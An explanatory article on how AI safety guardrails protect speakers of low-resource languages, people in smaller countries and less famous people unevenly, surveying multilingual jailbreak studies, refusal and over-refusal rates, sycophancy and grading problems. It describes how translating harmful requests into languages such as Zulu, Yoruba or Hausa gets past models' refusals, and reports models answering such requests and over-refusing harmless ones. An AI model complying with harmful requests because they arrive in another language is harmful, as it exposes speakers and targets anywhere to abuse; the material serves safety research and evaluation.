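# Uneven protection by AI safety guardrails across languages, countries and less famous people

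## What are safety guardrails, and when is their protection uneven?

Safety guardrails, or safeguards, are the mechanisms that stop an AI system from producing content its maker forbids. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous collections of text to continue whatever a user types. Without safeguards, a model will continue a request for a poison recipe much as it would one for soup. Companies therefore add safeguards that refuse dangerous requests, withhold election answers that may be wrong, and block faked pictures or recordings of real people.

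Protection is uneven when the same safeguard works better for some people than for others. Researchers have looked for such differences across languages, countries and levels of fame.

### Where a safeguard can sit

The first guardrail is refusal training, in which the developer takes a model that has finished its main training run and trains it further on harmful requests and the refusals it should give. This changes the model itself. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, a study of how chatbots handled the 2024 elections in the European Union and the United States, call changes to the underlying model "passive" moderation. They contrast it with "active" moderation, a layer on top of the model that can block an answer whatever the model would have said.

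The system prompt sits between the two. It is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It takes almost no effort to change, but it works only as far as the model follows it.

A moderation layer is a separate filter that checks the user's request, the model's answer, or both. Some filters match words against a list. Others use a guard model, a second model that only labels text as safe or unsafe. Stanusch and colleagues found signs of such a layer in the code of Copilot's web page. Microsoft had apparently added it for election questions in May 2024, and users who triggered it saw a stock reply that began "Looks like I can't respond to this topic". Outside developers who build products on a company's model can add layers of their own. *API safeguards tools*, a help page from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, suggests extra safety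 filters, a fixed menu of permitted prompts, and warnings or suspensions for users who repeatedly break the rules.

Likeness safeguards are rules or filters against generating the face, body or voice of a real person. They may act on a name in the request, on a photograph the user uploads, or on the finished image.

Enforcement after publication deals with content that has already left the system. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, counts demoting or removing content and suspending accounts as content moderation. Its drafters had users' posts in mind, however, and how well it fits chatbots is unsettled. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes automated action when rule-breaking reaches certain thresholds, with human reviewers for borderline cases.

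Some safeguards direct users to information instead of refusing a request, and these may be designed for only one country. The trade site Design & Reuse reports that during the 2024 US elections, Anthropic realised that Claude might give out old voting information and added a banner pointing users to TurboVote, an American source of election information.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a user in Kano, in northern Nigeria, writes to an image-generating chatbot in Hausa, the region's main language. The user asks for a realistic photograph of a named local councillor taking a bribe, with a caption telling voters that the election has moved to the following week. Another user makes the same request in English about a United States senator, and the company's rules forbid both requests.

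The first guardrail, refusal training, can already produce different results for the two requests. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that developers had designed most safety training around English, using large sets of labelled examples and human ratings that barely exist for most other languages. Refusals learned in English do not carry over reliably, so a model that declines the senator request may comply with the other one because it is in Hausa.

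Country matters more in the system prompt. An instruction about "federal elections" or "the November vote" covers a U.S. senator but not a candidate for a Nigerian council seat.

At the moderation layer, the language of a request and the country it concerns can both matter. A guard model must process Hausa well enough to recognise a harmful request in it, and a word list must include the Hausa words. The country can also change the result when the language stays the same. Stanusch and colleagues sent Copilot 20 pairs of questions that differed only in whether they concerned the EU or the US election. Across ten languages, the blocking rates for the two elections differed by only 2%, but in Dutch, Copilot blocked 45% of the questions about the US election and 25% of those about the EU election.

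The likeness safeguard depends on recognising the person's name. A filter has plenty of information for recognising a senator, but perhaps none for a councillor who appears on a handful of web pages. The check on the finished picture then has to read a Hausa caption and establish that the date in it is false. If the picture is published anyway, its removal depends on somebody reporting it and on a reviewer who reads Hausa and can find out who the councillor is.

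Because a harmful request has to get past every layer, modest differences at each layer can multiply. In an invented example, three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests in English and 40% in Hausa. If the layers miss requests independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful requests get past all three in English, and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, do in Hausa, so a fourfold difference at each layer becomes a 64-fold difference overall. Real layers are unlikely to be so independent. The same shortage of Hausa text weakens all of them, so a request that gets past one layer has a better than average chance of getting past the next, and the true Hausa figure would lie somewhere between 6.4% and 40%.

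### Many speakers, little text

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few annotated datasets, however many people speak it. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a developer can collect. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a widely used collection of web text for training models, which covers more than a thousand languages but excludes English. The table compares the collection's contents with rough numbers of speakers, including second-language speakers.

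| Language | Speakers (millions) | Web documents (millions) | Size of text (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 94 | 95.1 | 284.5 |
| Hausa | 94 | outside the 80 largest languages | under 2.4 |
| Korean | 82 | 60.9 | 213.4 |
| Amharic | 78 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Swahili | 95 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Finnish | 5 | 36.7 | 143.0 |

Hausa and Turkish have about the same number of speakers, yet the collection contains over a hundred times as much Turkish as Hausa. Finnish has a twentieth as many speakers as Swahili but thirty times as many documents. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that all African languages together supply less than 0.5% of the documents. Part of the skew comes from the source data. Common Crawl, which publishes a free archive of the web, acknowledges that its data has always been skewed towards English.

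The available text can cover a narrow range of subjects. The collection has 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. A model can learn a good deal of grammar from scripture, but little about subjects such as counterfeit medicine or polling stations.

Annotated data, meaning text that people have labelled for some purpose, is even scarcer, and safety training relies heavily on it. Although Hausa has a lively news media, *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) found very little or no labelled Hausa data for ordinary tasks such as sorting texts by topic or answering questions.

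Researchers do not agree on what counts as a "low-resource" language. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers that used the term and found definitions based on money and politics, the availability of speakers and experts, data and tools, and how much say a community has in what others build for it. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) criticises authors for applying the label without any threshold, even to Japanese and Chinese. Two studies of "low-resource languages" may therefore have tested very different kinds of language, so the names of the languages are more informative than the label. One common classification, which *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) adopts, puts about 94% of the world's languages in the low-resource class, with around 1.2 billion speakers in total.

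### Measuring protection

The usual measure is the unsafe response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a system answers in a harmful way. If testers send 200 harmful requests in Hausa and get 20 harmful answers, the rate is 10%.

A system that refused everything would score well on that number alone, so testers also measure over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request. A Hausa-speaking nurse who asks about the safe dose of a painkiller and is refused goes without information that an English-speaking colleague can get. Over-refusal is harder to judge on elections, because a company may deliberately block even innocent questions. Whether the block protects voters or only obstructs them depends on how reliable the answers would have been.

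A coverage gap is a difference in how well the same safeguard works for comparable requests that differ only in language, country or person. Two requests are comparable only if they are equally harmful and equally clear, and translation can change either. A gap can also involve both kinds of failure at once, with speakers of one language getting more harmful answers and more pointless refusals than speakers of another.

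### Two different harms

When guardrails are weak in a language, its speakers can be harmed even when they ask ordinary questions. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Isa Inuwa-Dutse in which an OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

People who speak no Hausa can also exploit weaker safeguards in that language by using a translation program, so the potential victims can live anywhere. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* showed that safeguards that hold in English can fail when requests are translated.

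These harms give a company different, and sometimes opposite, reasons to act. The harm to speakers depends on how many there are: a weakness in Hausa exposes tens of millions of people, while one in Scots Gaelic exposes few. The number of speakers hardly matters when people use a language to get around the safeguard, since a determined user needs only one weak language. A company that worried only about this second harm could switch off every language it had not tested, which would stop people from getting around the safeguard this way but leave Hausa speakers with no service.

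Safeguards against faking a person's likeness fit this scheme badly because the person left unprotected may never have used the chatbot. The councillor in the faked picture, for example, might have no way to see whether it refused the request or gave a warning.

### A gap is not a level

Equal treatment and good protection are separate things. Consider two invented systems and their unsafe response rates:

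| | English | Hausa | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% | 10% | 8 percentage points |
| System B | 30% | 30% | none |

System A gives harmful answers to Hausa speakers more often than to English speakers. System B gives them equally often to both groups, but a Hausa speaker is three times as likely to get one from B as from A. An auditor who looked only at the gap between languages would pass B and fail A, while one who looked only at the English results would miss the gap in A.

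Something like the move from A to B has happened with Copilot. Three months after their first tests, Stanusch and colleagues put 50 questions about the EU election to it again, in four languages. Protection had become more even across the languages, as the researchers had recommended, but mainly because it had fallen sharply where it had been strong. Copilot now blocked 30% of the questions in English, down from 90%, and 28% in Polish, down from 80%.

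The size of a gap also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. System A's rate is 10% in Hausa and 2% in English, which is a difference of 8 points or a ratio of five to one. If the company lowered the rates to 6% in Hausa and 1% in English, both groups would be safer, but the difference would shrink to 5 points while the ratio rose to six to one. A report can avoid this ambiguity by giving both rates.

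### When a difference may be justified

Some differences in a chatbot's answers between countries are legitimate because local laws require them. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but not in the United States, and France bars the publication of new opinion polls on the eve of a vote. Lemofouet and colleagues list at least one test collection, ML-Bench, that starts from regional regulations for this reason. Equal protection can itself require different content, since a slur or a dangerous folk remedy may exist in only one region.

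Laws apply to countries, but many languages are spoken in more than one country. German is also spoken in Austria and Switzerland, and Swahili in both Kenya and Tanzania, so a legal reason for treating two countries differently seldom justifies treating two languages differently. It also doesn't justify weaker protection for less famous people, such as the councillor in Kano. Where the law distinguishes by fame, it tends to allow more satire and criticism of prominent politicians than of private people, which would be a reason to protect less famous people more.

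Uneven protection is harder to judge when the reason is cost. Labelled data and reviewers are expensive, and a company can reasonably say that a chatbot with weaker safeguards in Hausa is more useful to Hausa speakers than no chatbot. Stanusch and colleagues reject that sort of reasoning for elections. They argue that because Microsoft had already accepted blocking as the remedy, it should apply the block in the languages of every country where it offers Copilot. Their argument is strongest where the safeguard is a simple block on a topic, which is cheap to extend. It has less force for refusal training, where someone has to write or collect the missing Hausa examples. In either case, expense explains the gap but doesn't change the rule, because a company that cites expense is still promising Hausa speakers the same protection as everyone else and delivering less.

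## How much less safe are AI models in low-resource languages?

The measurements that made this gap widely known come from the 2023 paper *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, which tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on 520 harmful requests in English and in machine translation into 12 other languages. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1% of the requests in English. In the four low-resource languages, it did so for 16% in Guarani, 29% in Hmong, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. The rate was below 15% in each of the eight better-resourced languages. Later work usually quotes 79%, which is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages. That rate applies to someone who tries each request in all four languages, not to someone who uses only one.

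*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. Native speakers translated 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages, and the researchers sent the translations unaltered to ChatGPT and GPT-4. They published the prompts as a dataset, MultiJail, which later studies have reused. ChatGPT's unsafe response rate averaged 4% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, 11% in Arabic, Korean and Thai, and 15% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. GPT-4's rates were 4%, 4% and 10%. The results are commonly summarized as showing that speakers of low-resource languages met unsafe answers about three times as often as speakers of well-resourced languages other than English. Compared with English, where both models stayed below 1%, the rate in low-resource languages was about 24 times as high for ChatGPT and 11 times as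 high for GPT-4.

### Small open models rarely refuse

Most studies since then have tested small open models, which anyone can download and run. A typical one has 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Researchers like these models because they are cheap to run and easy to inspect. Small models also matter because people with poor internet connections may be able to run one on their own device but not to use a large one remotely, as Shah, Singh and colleagues pointed out in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026).

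In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found a very large gap between languages in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They machine-translated 385 harmful English prompts and grouped 18 languages into four tiers by how much training text exists, with English and Spanish in tier 1 and Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní in tier 4. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of the prompts in tier 1 and more than 70% in tiers 3 and 4. It failed to refuse 97% in Zulu and all of them in Yoruba. The average failure rate in tier 4 was close to 80% for Llama, about 55% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and about 35% for Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B.

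The decline looked abrupt rather than gradual. Ifebi and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompts and counted the combinations of language and wording in which a model mostly refused. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the combinations in tier 2 but only 31% in tier 3, and Qwen's share fell from 88% to 50%. The tiers are coarse, though. Hindi and Swahili are both in tier 3, yet Llama failed to refuse only 15% of the plainly translated Hindi prompts, while Qwen and Aya failed to refuse about 95% of the Swahili ones.

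In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested the same Llama model and found a much smaller gap. He ran 75 prompts from HarmBench, a standard English collection of harmful requests, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small guard model labelled none of the 75 English answers as unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers (9%) to the translated prompts.

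*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 400 prompts translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. More than half of the prompts were written for the study, about Nigerian politics, ethnic relations and locally available materials. Two native speakers of each language scored a sample of the answers, about 120 for each model in each language, and a third person settled disagreements.

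All three studies therefore report a failure rate for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba:

| Study | English | Yoruba | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ifebi and colleagues | about 8% (tier 1 average) | 100% | any answer that a classifier did not label a refusal |
| Gaikwad | 0% | 9% | an answer that a guard model labelled unsafe |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | 34% | 11% | harmful content, as judged by people |

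The figures conflict less than they seem to. Anyanwu and colleagues found that Llama refused none of the Yoruba prompts, which agrees with the 100% in the first row. But only 8% of its answers showed an understanding of the prompt, and some repeated the prompt word for word. Ifebi and colleagues filtered out incoherent answers by checking that each one was in the right language, had valid characters and was at least 20 characters long, but a Yoruba prompt copied back in full would pass all three checks.

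The first row is best read as measuring how often refusal training fails to take effect, and the other two as measuring how much harm results. For a Yoruba speaker using this model today, the harm is fairly limited because the model is hardly usable in Yoruba. That is poor protection, since it will disappear as soon as a developer improves the model's Yoruba without improving its refusals.

### Models that understand but do not refuse

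GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, refused 47% of the English prompts but only 1% of the Yoruba ones, and it understood Yoruba well enough to give usable answers. Its unsafe response rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. The table gives the results from Anyanwu and colleagues for all six models.

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Yoruba | Unsafe, Pidgin | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
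|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 47% | 1% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 38% | 0% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 21% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 34% | 1% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 5% | 0% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 69% | 55% | 92% |

Qwen3 had the lowest unsafe response rate in Yoruba, at 1%, but it understood almost nothing. Pidgin gives a fairer comparison because every model understood at least half of the prompts. Qwen3 and both Llama models had unsafe response rates 12 to 15 percentage points higher in Pidgin than in English. GPT-4o mini's rate was 5 points higher, which could easily be chance because each rate is based on about 120 answers.

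The comprehension scores also need some caution. By this measure, GPT-4o mini understood only 50% of the English prompts, fewer than in Yoruba, which is hard to believe. The most likely explanation is that its refusals are short stock phrases, which don't show a grader whether the model understood the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%, so it must have given at least some harmful answers without understanding the prompt, perhaps by repeating an abusive one.

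Two models' results are evidence against simple explanations of the gap. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as safe in Yoruba and Pidgin as in English, and it understood over 90% of the prompts in both low-resource languages, so a model can be competent in such a language without being unsafe in it. Aya 101 understood little Yoruba, although Yoruba was one of its 101 training languages, and it had the highest unsafe response rate in English of the six models.

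### Larger and newer models

The gap is smaller, and sometimes absent, in larger and more recent open models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight of them on 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages, using another AI model as the grader. It also measured over-refusal by sending each model harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones.

| Model | Unsafe, original English | Unsafe, translated (average) | Harmless requests refused |
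|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |

Olmo, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS appeared about equally safe in English, but after translation Olmo gave harmful answers to roughly one request in seven, and the other two to fewer than one in 200. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the 70-billion-parameter Apertus did worse after translation than the 8-billion-parameter one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS had one of the lowest unsafe response rates but also refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. That figure is probably too high, because when Neuwinger and colleagues had people check a sample of these supposedly harmless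 prompts, the raters agreed that they were harmless only 65% of the time.

Results were mostly similar on a second set of 500 requests in 44 languages. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS stayed below 1%, while Olmo rose from 3% to 11% and the larger Apertus from 3% to 14%. Google's Gemma had been slightly safer in translation on the first set, but on the second its rate rose from 0.8% to 3.2%.

Llama 3.3 70B did worst in English on both sets, yet Anyanwu and colleagues found it nearly twice as unsafe in Yoruba as in English. Both results can be right, because the first is an average over dozens of languages, most of which have far more text available than Yoruba, and that average can hide very bad results in a few of them. The prompts also differed, since HarmBench contains nothing about relations between Nigerian ethnic groups.

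The evidence is thinner for commercial models. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 and reported that it refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with some two million speakers. These numbers are weak because there were only 14 prompts per language, so a single prompt moves a rate by 7 points. The grading program also searched for English phrases such as "I cannot" and could count a refusal written in Hausa as compliance. In addition, the English prompts were blunt requests, while many of the others used a story or a historical pretext, so the differences may partly reflect framing rather than language. Even if refusals did fall, harmful answers may not have risen by the same amount. When Anyanwu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in Yoruba, it also refused 55% of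 the prompts, but native speakers judged only 6% of its answers harmful.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that commercial chatbots from five companies refused most single requests translated into four African languages. Language had no statistically significant effect on how often the answers were harmful.

Progress since 2023 is therefore likely but hard to quantify. Gaikwad compares his 9% with the 79% for GPT-4 and attributes the difference to two more years of multilingual safety training. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because his 9% is an average over single languages while the 79% combines four. The two studies also used different models, prompts and graders. None of the studies described here tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so outsiders depend largely on what the developers publish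 about them.

### Translated prompts and local ones

Except for the Nigerian prompts and some of Faruna's, the requests in these tests came from English collections, so they cover topics that English speakers ask about. Someone making a real request in Hausa may name a local poison, use a proverb or refer to a local feud.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared how four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters responded to two versions of harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected a literal translation for the first version and rewrote the questions to fit local life and ways of speaking for the second.

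They considered AI graders too unreliable in these languages to report a compliance rate, so they calculated the probability that a model would produce any of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. This probability averaged 1.05% for the literal versions and 1.15% for the localised ones. It was nearly 4% in Hausa and about 0.2% in each of the other three languages. The models were so unlikely to refuse a literal translation that local wording could hardly lower the probability further.

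Oppong and colleagues also examined the pattern of activity inside the models that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English. In most pairings of a model with an African language, less than 10% of that pattern appeared. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at 27%. Native speakers who read the answers found that Llama also refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other three languages.

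A 1% chance of a standard refusal does not mean that 99% of the answers were harmful. The count would miss refusals in unusual words or in the wrong language, and a model that produces gibberish will rarely produce a refusal. The native speakers saw plenty of gibberish. Qwen2.5 garbled the Amharic script, and AfriqueQwen copied prompts and inserted Bible verses into its Twi answers. The verses are consistent with the large share of scripture in web text in small languages. But the native speakers also saw Mistral comply with a harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili.

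In larger models, localising a prompt affects which requests fail, meaning they get a harmful answer, more than how many fail. Neuwinger and colleagues made versions of their translated prompts that named real local groups, institutions and events. Most of the models gave slightly fewer harmful answers to these than to the plain translations. When only the names differed, the two versions failed about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that failed did so in both versions. Of those that failed in just one version, about 45% failed in the local one. A developer who fixed every failure found with plain translations would therefore still miss many.

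### Some kinds of request lose more protection than others

In the Nigerian study, the models' protection against requests for dangerous instructions weakened least outside English. The six models together refused 52% of these requests and answered 27% harmfully in both English and Pidgin. For political manipulation, such as inventing a quotation from a politician, the refusal rate fell from 40% in English to 32% in Pidgin and 12% in Yoruba. Requests to stereotype an ethnic, religious or gender group had the highest unsafe response rate in Pidgin, at 44%. Anyanwu and colleagues conclude that safeguards detect an openly dangerous request more easily than one whose harm depends on social context.

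The pattern was different in 2023, when prompts in low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards most often on terrorism, financial manipulation and misinformation, according to *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. Developers may have concentrated on the most dangerous instructions since then, but the models and prompts differ too much to be sure.

Gaikwad also found that Llama failed more often on HarmBench prompts that come with background information the model has to take into account. In the five languages other than English, it gave unsafe answers to 24 of these 125 prompts (19%) and to 11 of the 250 prompts that stood alone (4%).

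The clearest evidence that the task matters comes from Singapore. Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, gave six models three tasks in English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, the local English-based creole. In the first task, the model replied to a hateful remark in a conversation. In the second, it filled the blank in a hateful sentence, choosing from a list of social groups or answering that it was not sure. The third task asked for an engaging tweet that conveyed a hateful statement. The researchers used between 1,581 and 2,563 statements per language for the conversations and the tweets, and between 121 and 182 for the blanks. GPT-4o mini gave these results:

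| Task | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful reply in conversation | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Named a group in the blank | 3% | 9% | 40% | 8% | 73% |
| Hateful tweet | 2% | 32% | 15% | 16% | 45% |

GPT-4o mini has a coverage gap of 43 percentage points between English and Tamil when it is asked to write hateful tweets, but a negligible gap in ordinary conversation. Ordinary conversation gives a model little prompting to produce hate, so a weak safeguard makes no difference there. The tweet task requests hate directly, and only the safeguard can prevent it. GPT-4o mini also graded the replies and tweets, including its own, but the researchers checked a sample and found that its labels largely agreed with people's.

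The amount of available text cannot fully explain these gaps. Chinese is one of the best-resourced languages, yet Llama 3.1 8B wrote hateful tweets in 75% of the Chinese cases, compared with 33% in English and 57% in Tamil. Qwen2.5 7B, which comes from a Chinese company, had rates of 5% in Chinese, 0.1% in English and 36% in both Singlish and Tamil. Singlish is so close to English that a model almost certainly understands it, but every model wrote more hateful tweets in Singlish than in English.

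Training a model for a region did not reliably help either. Two of the six models Hu and colleagues tested had been adapted to Southeast Asian languages. One, SEA-LION, gave hateful replies in at most about 1% of conversations in every language. The other, SeaLLM, did so in 15% of Tamil conversations, the highest rate of the six.

### Agreeing with a dangerous premise

A chatbot can do harm by agreeing with a user's false belief, even when the user hasn't asked for anything it should refuse. For example, it might agree that two drugs are perfectly safe together when they aren't. Researchers call this tendency to endorse whatever the user believes "sycophancy."

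Shah and colleagues measured it in six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, across 38 languages and 33 topics. The models wrote no answers of their own. For each prompt the researchers supplied two finished replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined. They then calculated how probable the model found each reply, averaged over its tokens (words or pieces of words) so that length would not decide the matter:

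score = (log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token N)) / N

A prompt counted as sycophantic if the agreeing reply had the higher score. The study covered 1.1 million such choices. The researchers sorted the languages into three groups, with 19 high-resource languages, 14 low-resource languages (including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu), and five languages (including Khmer, Lao and Burmese) that hardly appear in the data developers use to train models to follow instructions.

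| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost no training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 32% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% | 43% | 45% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37% | 47% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 53% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 27% | 39% |
| Sarvam-M | 21% | 20% | 57% |

The rise was about as large on dangerous topics as on neutral ones. From the first group of languages to the last, Qwen's rate rose 18 percentage points on neutral topics such as technology and entertainment, and 20 points on dangerous ones such as illegal activities and drug use.

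The method has a weakness in the languages where the results look worst. A model that did not understand Khmer would choose between the two replies roughly at random and score around 50%, so scores of 55% or 57% may reflect confusion as much as a readiness to agree. Confusion is a less likely explanation on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, where several models chose the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time. The scores also measure preferences between prepared sentences, so they do not show how often a user would receive a dangerous endorsement.

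Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, agreed no more often in the low-resource group, which includes several of those languages, than in the high-resource group. But its agreement rate nearly tripled in the last group.

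## How much of a measured language gap is real?

The size of a measured gap depends partly on how the testers translated the prompts, what they counted as a failure and who graded the answers. In small open models, the gap is usually too large for these choices to explain. In commercial models, the gap is often only a few percentage points, so measurement error can be as large as the gap and can reverse its direction.

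### Prompts that change in translation

A comparison between languages is fair only if the translation preserves the harmful request. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had native speakers check the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of the MultiJail prompts. Of 945 translations, the checkers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, even though native speakers had produced the dataset. In Bengali, a request to "hot-wire" a car had become a question about warming one up. "Drugs" had become "medicine" in a prompt about selling them to children. A Chinese prompt about drugging someone's drink had become a question about how to drink it in secret.

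Such errors can make a model look either less safe or safer than it is. A model has no reason to refuse a question about warming up a car, so it answers. If the grader marks that answer as harmful, the result counts a failure that didn't happen. A safe mark, on the other hand, may hide a failure that the real request would have exposed. Graders marked only 43% of the answers to the Bengali car prompt as safe, compared with 91% for the Chinese drink prompt.

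The English originals have faults too. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model rate the 315 English prompts, and it rated 45 as mostly or entirely harmless. Native speakers had already noticed one such prompt, which asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses this prompt gets credit for safety even though it has over-refused.

Translation quality varies between datasets. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), reviewers approved about 97% of a sample of machine-translated prompts. But an average like that can hide problems with particular topics. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues observed in *Lost in Translation?* (2026) that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others become distorted or disappear.

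Even a perfectly translated prompt can stop being harmful if the law is different where speakers of the new language live. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by public bodies from eight countries and the European Union. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, noticed that a prompt about violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" made no sense for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

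### What to do with a garbled answer

Garbled answers are neither refusals nor any use to a criminal, and how testers count them can change the result a great deal. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports how GPT-4o graded a Llama 3 8B model's answers to the MultiJail prompts. In English it labelled 305 answers safe, 9 unsafe and none invalid. In Swahili it labelled 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. Those counts give three different failure rates:

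| Treatment of invalid answers | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 3% | 41% |
| Left out | 3% | 59% |
| Counted as failures to refuse | 3% | 72% |

The gap is therefore large under every rule, ranging from 39 to 69 percentage points. It stays large with another grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, which gives Swahili rates of 42%, 55% and 65%.

Poor comprehension made Qwen3 look safe in Yoruba, and it can also make models look safe when harmful text appears in an image. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with such images. They gave harmful answers much less often when the text was in a non-English script, but mostly because they failed to recognise what the text meant.

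*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that testers change what they are comparing if they keep only the prompts that the model understood. If a model understands only the simplest Swahili prompts, for example, they would be comparing its Swahili score on simple prompts with its English score on the full set. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on African languages, instead scores safe handling and language quality separately, so that garbled text is not counted as a refusal.

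If a model refuses fewer harmful requests in a language only because it understands that language poorly, it should also do badly on harmless requests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests fell from 88% in high-resource languages to 44% in low-resource ones, averaged over several model families, while the models often still answered the harmless requests. This is some of the best evidence that part of the gap is real.

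### Graders that misread answers

Most large studies use an AI model as the grader, because people who can read thousands of answers in Igbo or Lao are hard to find. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI graders and found that most used a single grader and tended to rely on it too much. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders disagree about which answers are safe even in English.

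Much of a grader's error cancels out in a comparison between languages if it is equally strict or lenient in all of them, but the errors differ by language. In the joint test, the AI grader and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed on 5% or less in the other four languages, including Swahili, so disagreement did not simply rise as the amount of available text in a language fell.

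In Japanese, the grader's only errors were accepting answers that human reviewers judged unacceptable. The reviewers rejected 81 of one model's 400 answers, but the grader rejected only 41 of these, so a study that relied on it would have reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. For the other model, the reviewers rejected 30 answers and the grader 11. Across languages, the most common cause of disagreement was answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. In Swahili, the grader also failed to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). The true disagreement may be larger, because the reviewers could see the grader's verdicts while making their own.

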